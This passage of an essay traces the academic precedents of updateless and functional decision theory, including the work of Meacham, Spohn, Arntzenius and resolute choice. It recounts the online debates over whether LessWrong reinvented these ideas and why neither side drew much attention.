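A one-sentence acknowledgement gives credit but doesn't show whether the new theory improves on the older ones. In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares compare functional decision theory only with the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It does better than the causal theory in Newcomb's problem, better than the evidential theory in the smoking case, and better than both in Parfit's story of the stranded traveller. The causal version of Meacham's rule can match all three results if the agent's initial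 credences date from before anyone predicts her behaviour.

Timelines Wiki shows a similar gap in LessWrong's informal history. Its timeline covers updateless decision theory and its relatives in detail but has no entry for Arntzenius, Meacham or Spohn. A list of things still to add includes "Something about Spohn" and quotes a passage that calls Meacham's procedure "similar to that of Dai". The passage also credits Gauthier with choosing by "global policy selection", and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne with applying this idea to an infinite decision problem. The latter credit is generous, because Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought in their 2004 paper that a plan would help Eve only if she could bind herself to it.

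### The argument over reinvention

People argued about precedents on LessWrong some time after the journal published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and apparently before November 2024. Dai had written that he found it curious that academics had neither taken up nor rediscovered his ideas. He concluded that academia had blind spots and wondered how big they were.

Kollin replied that it was unclear how much updateless decision theory differed from ideas philosophers already had, such as McClennen's resolute choice and Meacham's cohesive decision theory. Kollin also suggested Spohn, Poellinger's discussion of Spohn, and an unpublished theory by Fisher based on dispositions for the idea that a choice settles more than a single act. A commenter called Sami reversed Dai's question, asking how big LessWrong's blind spots were. Resolute choice had been in the literature since the early 1990s, and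 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers it in its introductory entry on dynamic choice.

Dai thought this was unfair. He accepted that parts of his theory had academic analogues, but said that nobody in the academic literature seemed to have joined them into one theory, at least before *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He had believed this because the paper's authors must have searched the literature and would have told him about a close match, because he thought he had also read the related papers they cited, and because the reviewers had not made them use the name of an existing theory. Dai remembered coming across Meacham and Spohn, but said he had forgotten them because he hadn't worked on decision theory for several years. He added that both had published after he wrote about his own theory.

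Another commenter found blind spots unsurprising in a small community that writes in its spare time but more surprising in a large profession. Kollin defended Sami because Dai's opening remarks read as if Dai had not considered that he might have reinvented something himself. Dai replied that he had considered it and had good reason to think he had not.

Dai's narrower claim is correct, since Meacham and Spohn each had only some parts of his theory, but his opening complaint is wrong because a philosopher had independently arrived at arguably its most distinctive part. Dai is right about when the two journal articles were published, but Spohn's argument was in print by 2003 and Meacham's draft was complete in May 2009.

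Dai had known of at least one partial precedent since September 2009, when he cited a 1997 paper containing an idea similar to updatelessness in a post about a puzzle called the absent-minded driver. As he recalled, the paper's authors didn't like the idea.

The subject came up again on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users overlap with LessWrong's. In *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, posted on 17 October, Arepo (2024) invited readers to list the community's concepts and match each with earlier academic work. On 2 November, DiGiovanni added an entry headed *Updateless decision theory and logical decision theory*. Logical decision theory is a collective name for theories on which a choice settles the output of a computation. DiGiovanni then replied with the precedents, matching updateless decision theory with resolute choice and logical decision theory with Spohn's version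 of causal decision theory. Nobody else replied to the entry.

DiGiovanni's answer leaves out Meacham, whose rule is a better match for updateless decision theory than resolute choice is. But resolute choice is almost twenty years older than Dai's post, while Meacham's rule preceded it by only a few months. Ben Millwood, also in the thread, distinguished reinventing an idea from rebranding one the community had taken from academics. Judging by the dates, Dai reinvented Meacham's idea rather than rebranding it.

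### Why neither side attracted much attention

Meacham's rule is easy to miss because it comes near the end of the nineteen-page May 2009 draft, takes up only a few paragraphs and some notes, and isn't mentioned in the title or abstract. The paper argues against the Binding Principle, the excuse that an agent failed only because she couldn't bind herself. Meacham uses the rule mainly as a counterexample, to show that a rule can avoid disaster without binding. He doesn't recommend it, and he says in his conclusion that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible. Kollin thought that few people discuss cohesive decision theory, perhaps because the published paper also addresses the theory's independent interest only in a footnote.

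Meacham's proposal is the most like updateless decision theory, but it seems to have attracted the least discussion of the three. Arntzenius received far more attention. Joyce, Ahmed and Price, Plommer and Weatherson all responded to his arguments or took up his way of treating unstable decisions. He had stated his criticisms in the title and abstract, and they concerned the two theories that most decision theorists already held. Spohn also drew replies, including some from Poellinger and from Viger and colleagues.

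Dai never wrote up updateless decision theory as a journal article, and both he and Kollin thought it was not rigorous enough. The philosopher Hilary Greaves made a similar criticism on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. She said that nobody had written up timeless, updateless and functional decision theory with the precision usual in discussions of causal and evidential decision theory, so she could not tell whether they were a real competitor or only "some intriguing ideas". Dai largely accepted this. He also admitted that he disliked writing academic papers, and felt that the publication of functional decision theory had come close enough.

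Functional decision theory had been written up, but it too met resistance. Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended that the authors revise it heavily and resubmit. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support among philosophers. He also thought the theory was wrong, but treated that as a separate matter. In 2019, MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationalist community took the theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public.

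Better presentation might not have changed many minds. According to Kollin, most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or incoherent, and those who have commented on LessWrong's theories have mostly been critical. Kollin had not seen a good case for paying in counterfactual mugging and did not see why philosophers should concentrate on the features that interested Dai. Philosophers have many other questions to work on, such as how to choose when one hasn't thought of all the possibilities.

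Dai replied that his combination of ideas had seemed to solve many problems at once. People on LessWrong were excited at first, then found more and more difficulties with no clear solution. Dai had expected some academics to go through the same stages. But the items on his list of open problems struck Kollin as unclear, misconceived or easy to answer.

People may disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Dai was not certain that a person should pay Omega, but he was more confident that people should build AI systems that would. Kollin thought LessWrong discussions often confuse three questions: whether it is rational to be updateless, whether to build an updateless AI, and whether advanced AIs would choose to become updateless. Dai suspected that academic philosophers take self-centred values more for granted and are less interested in AI, which would make plan-based rules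 less attractive to them.

A few writers have nevertheless discussed the two literatures together. Greene discusses Meacham's rule as one of several theories designed for success, and Schwarz raises the same objection to both Meacham's theory and functional decision theory. Barnett compares his own policy-based theory with those of Spohn and Meacham and with a version of updateless decision theory that uses causal graphs, but his comparison has no section on Arntzenius.
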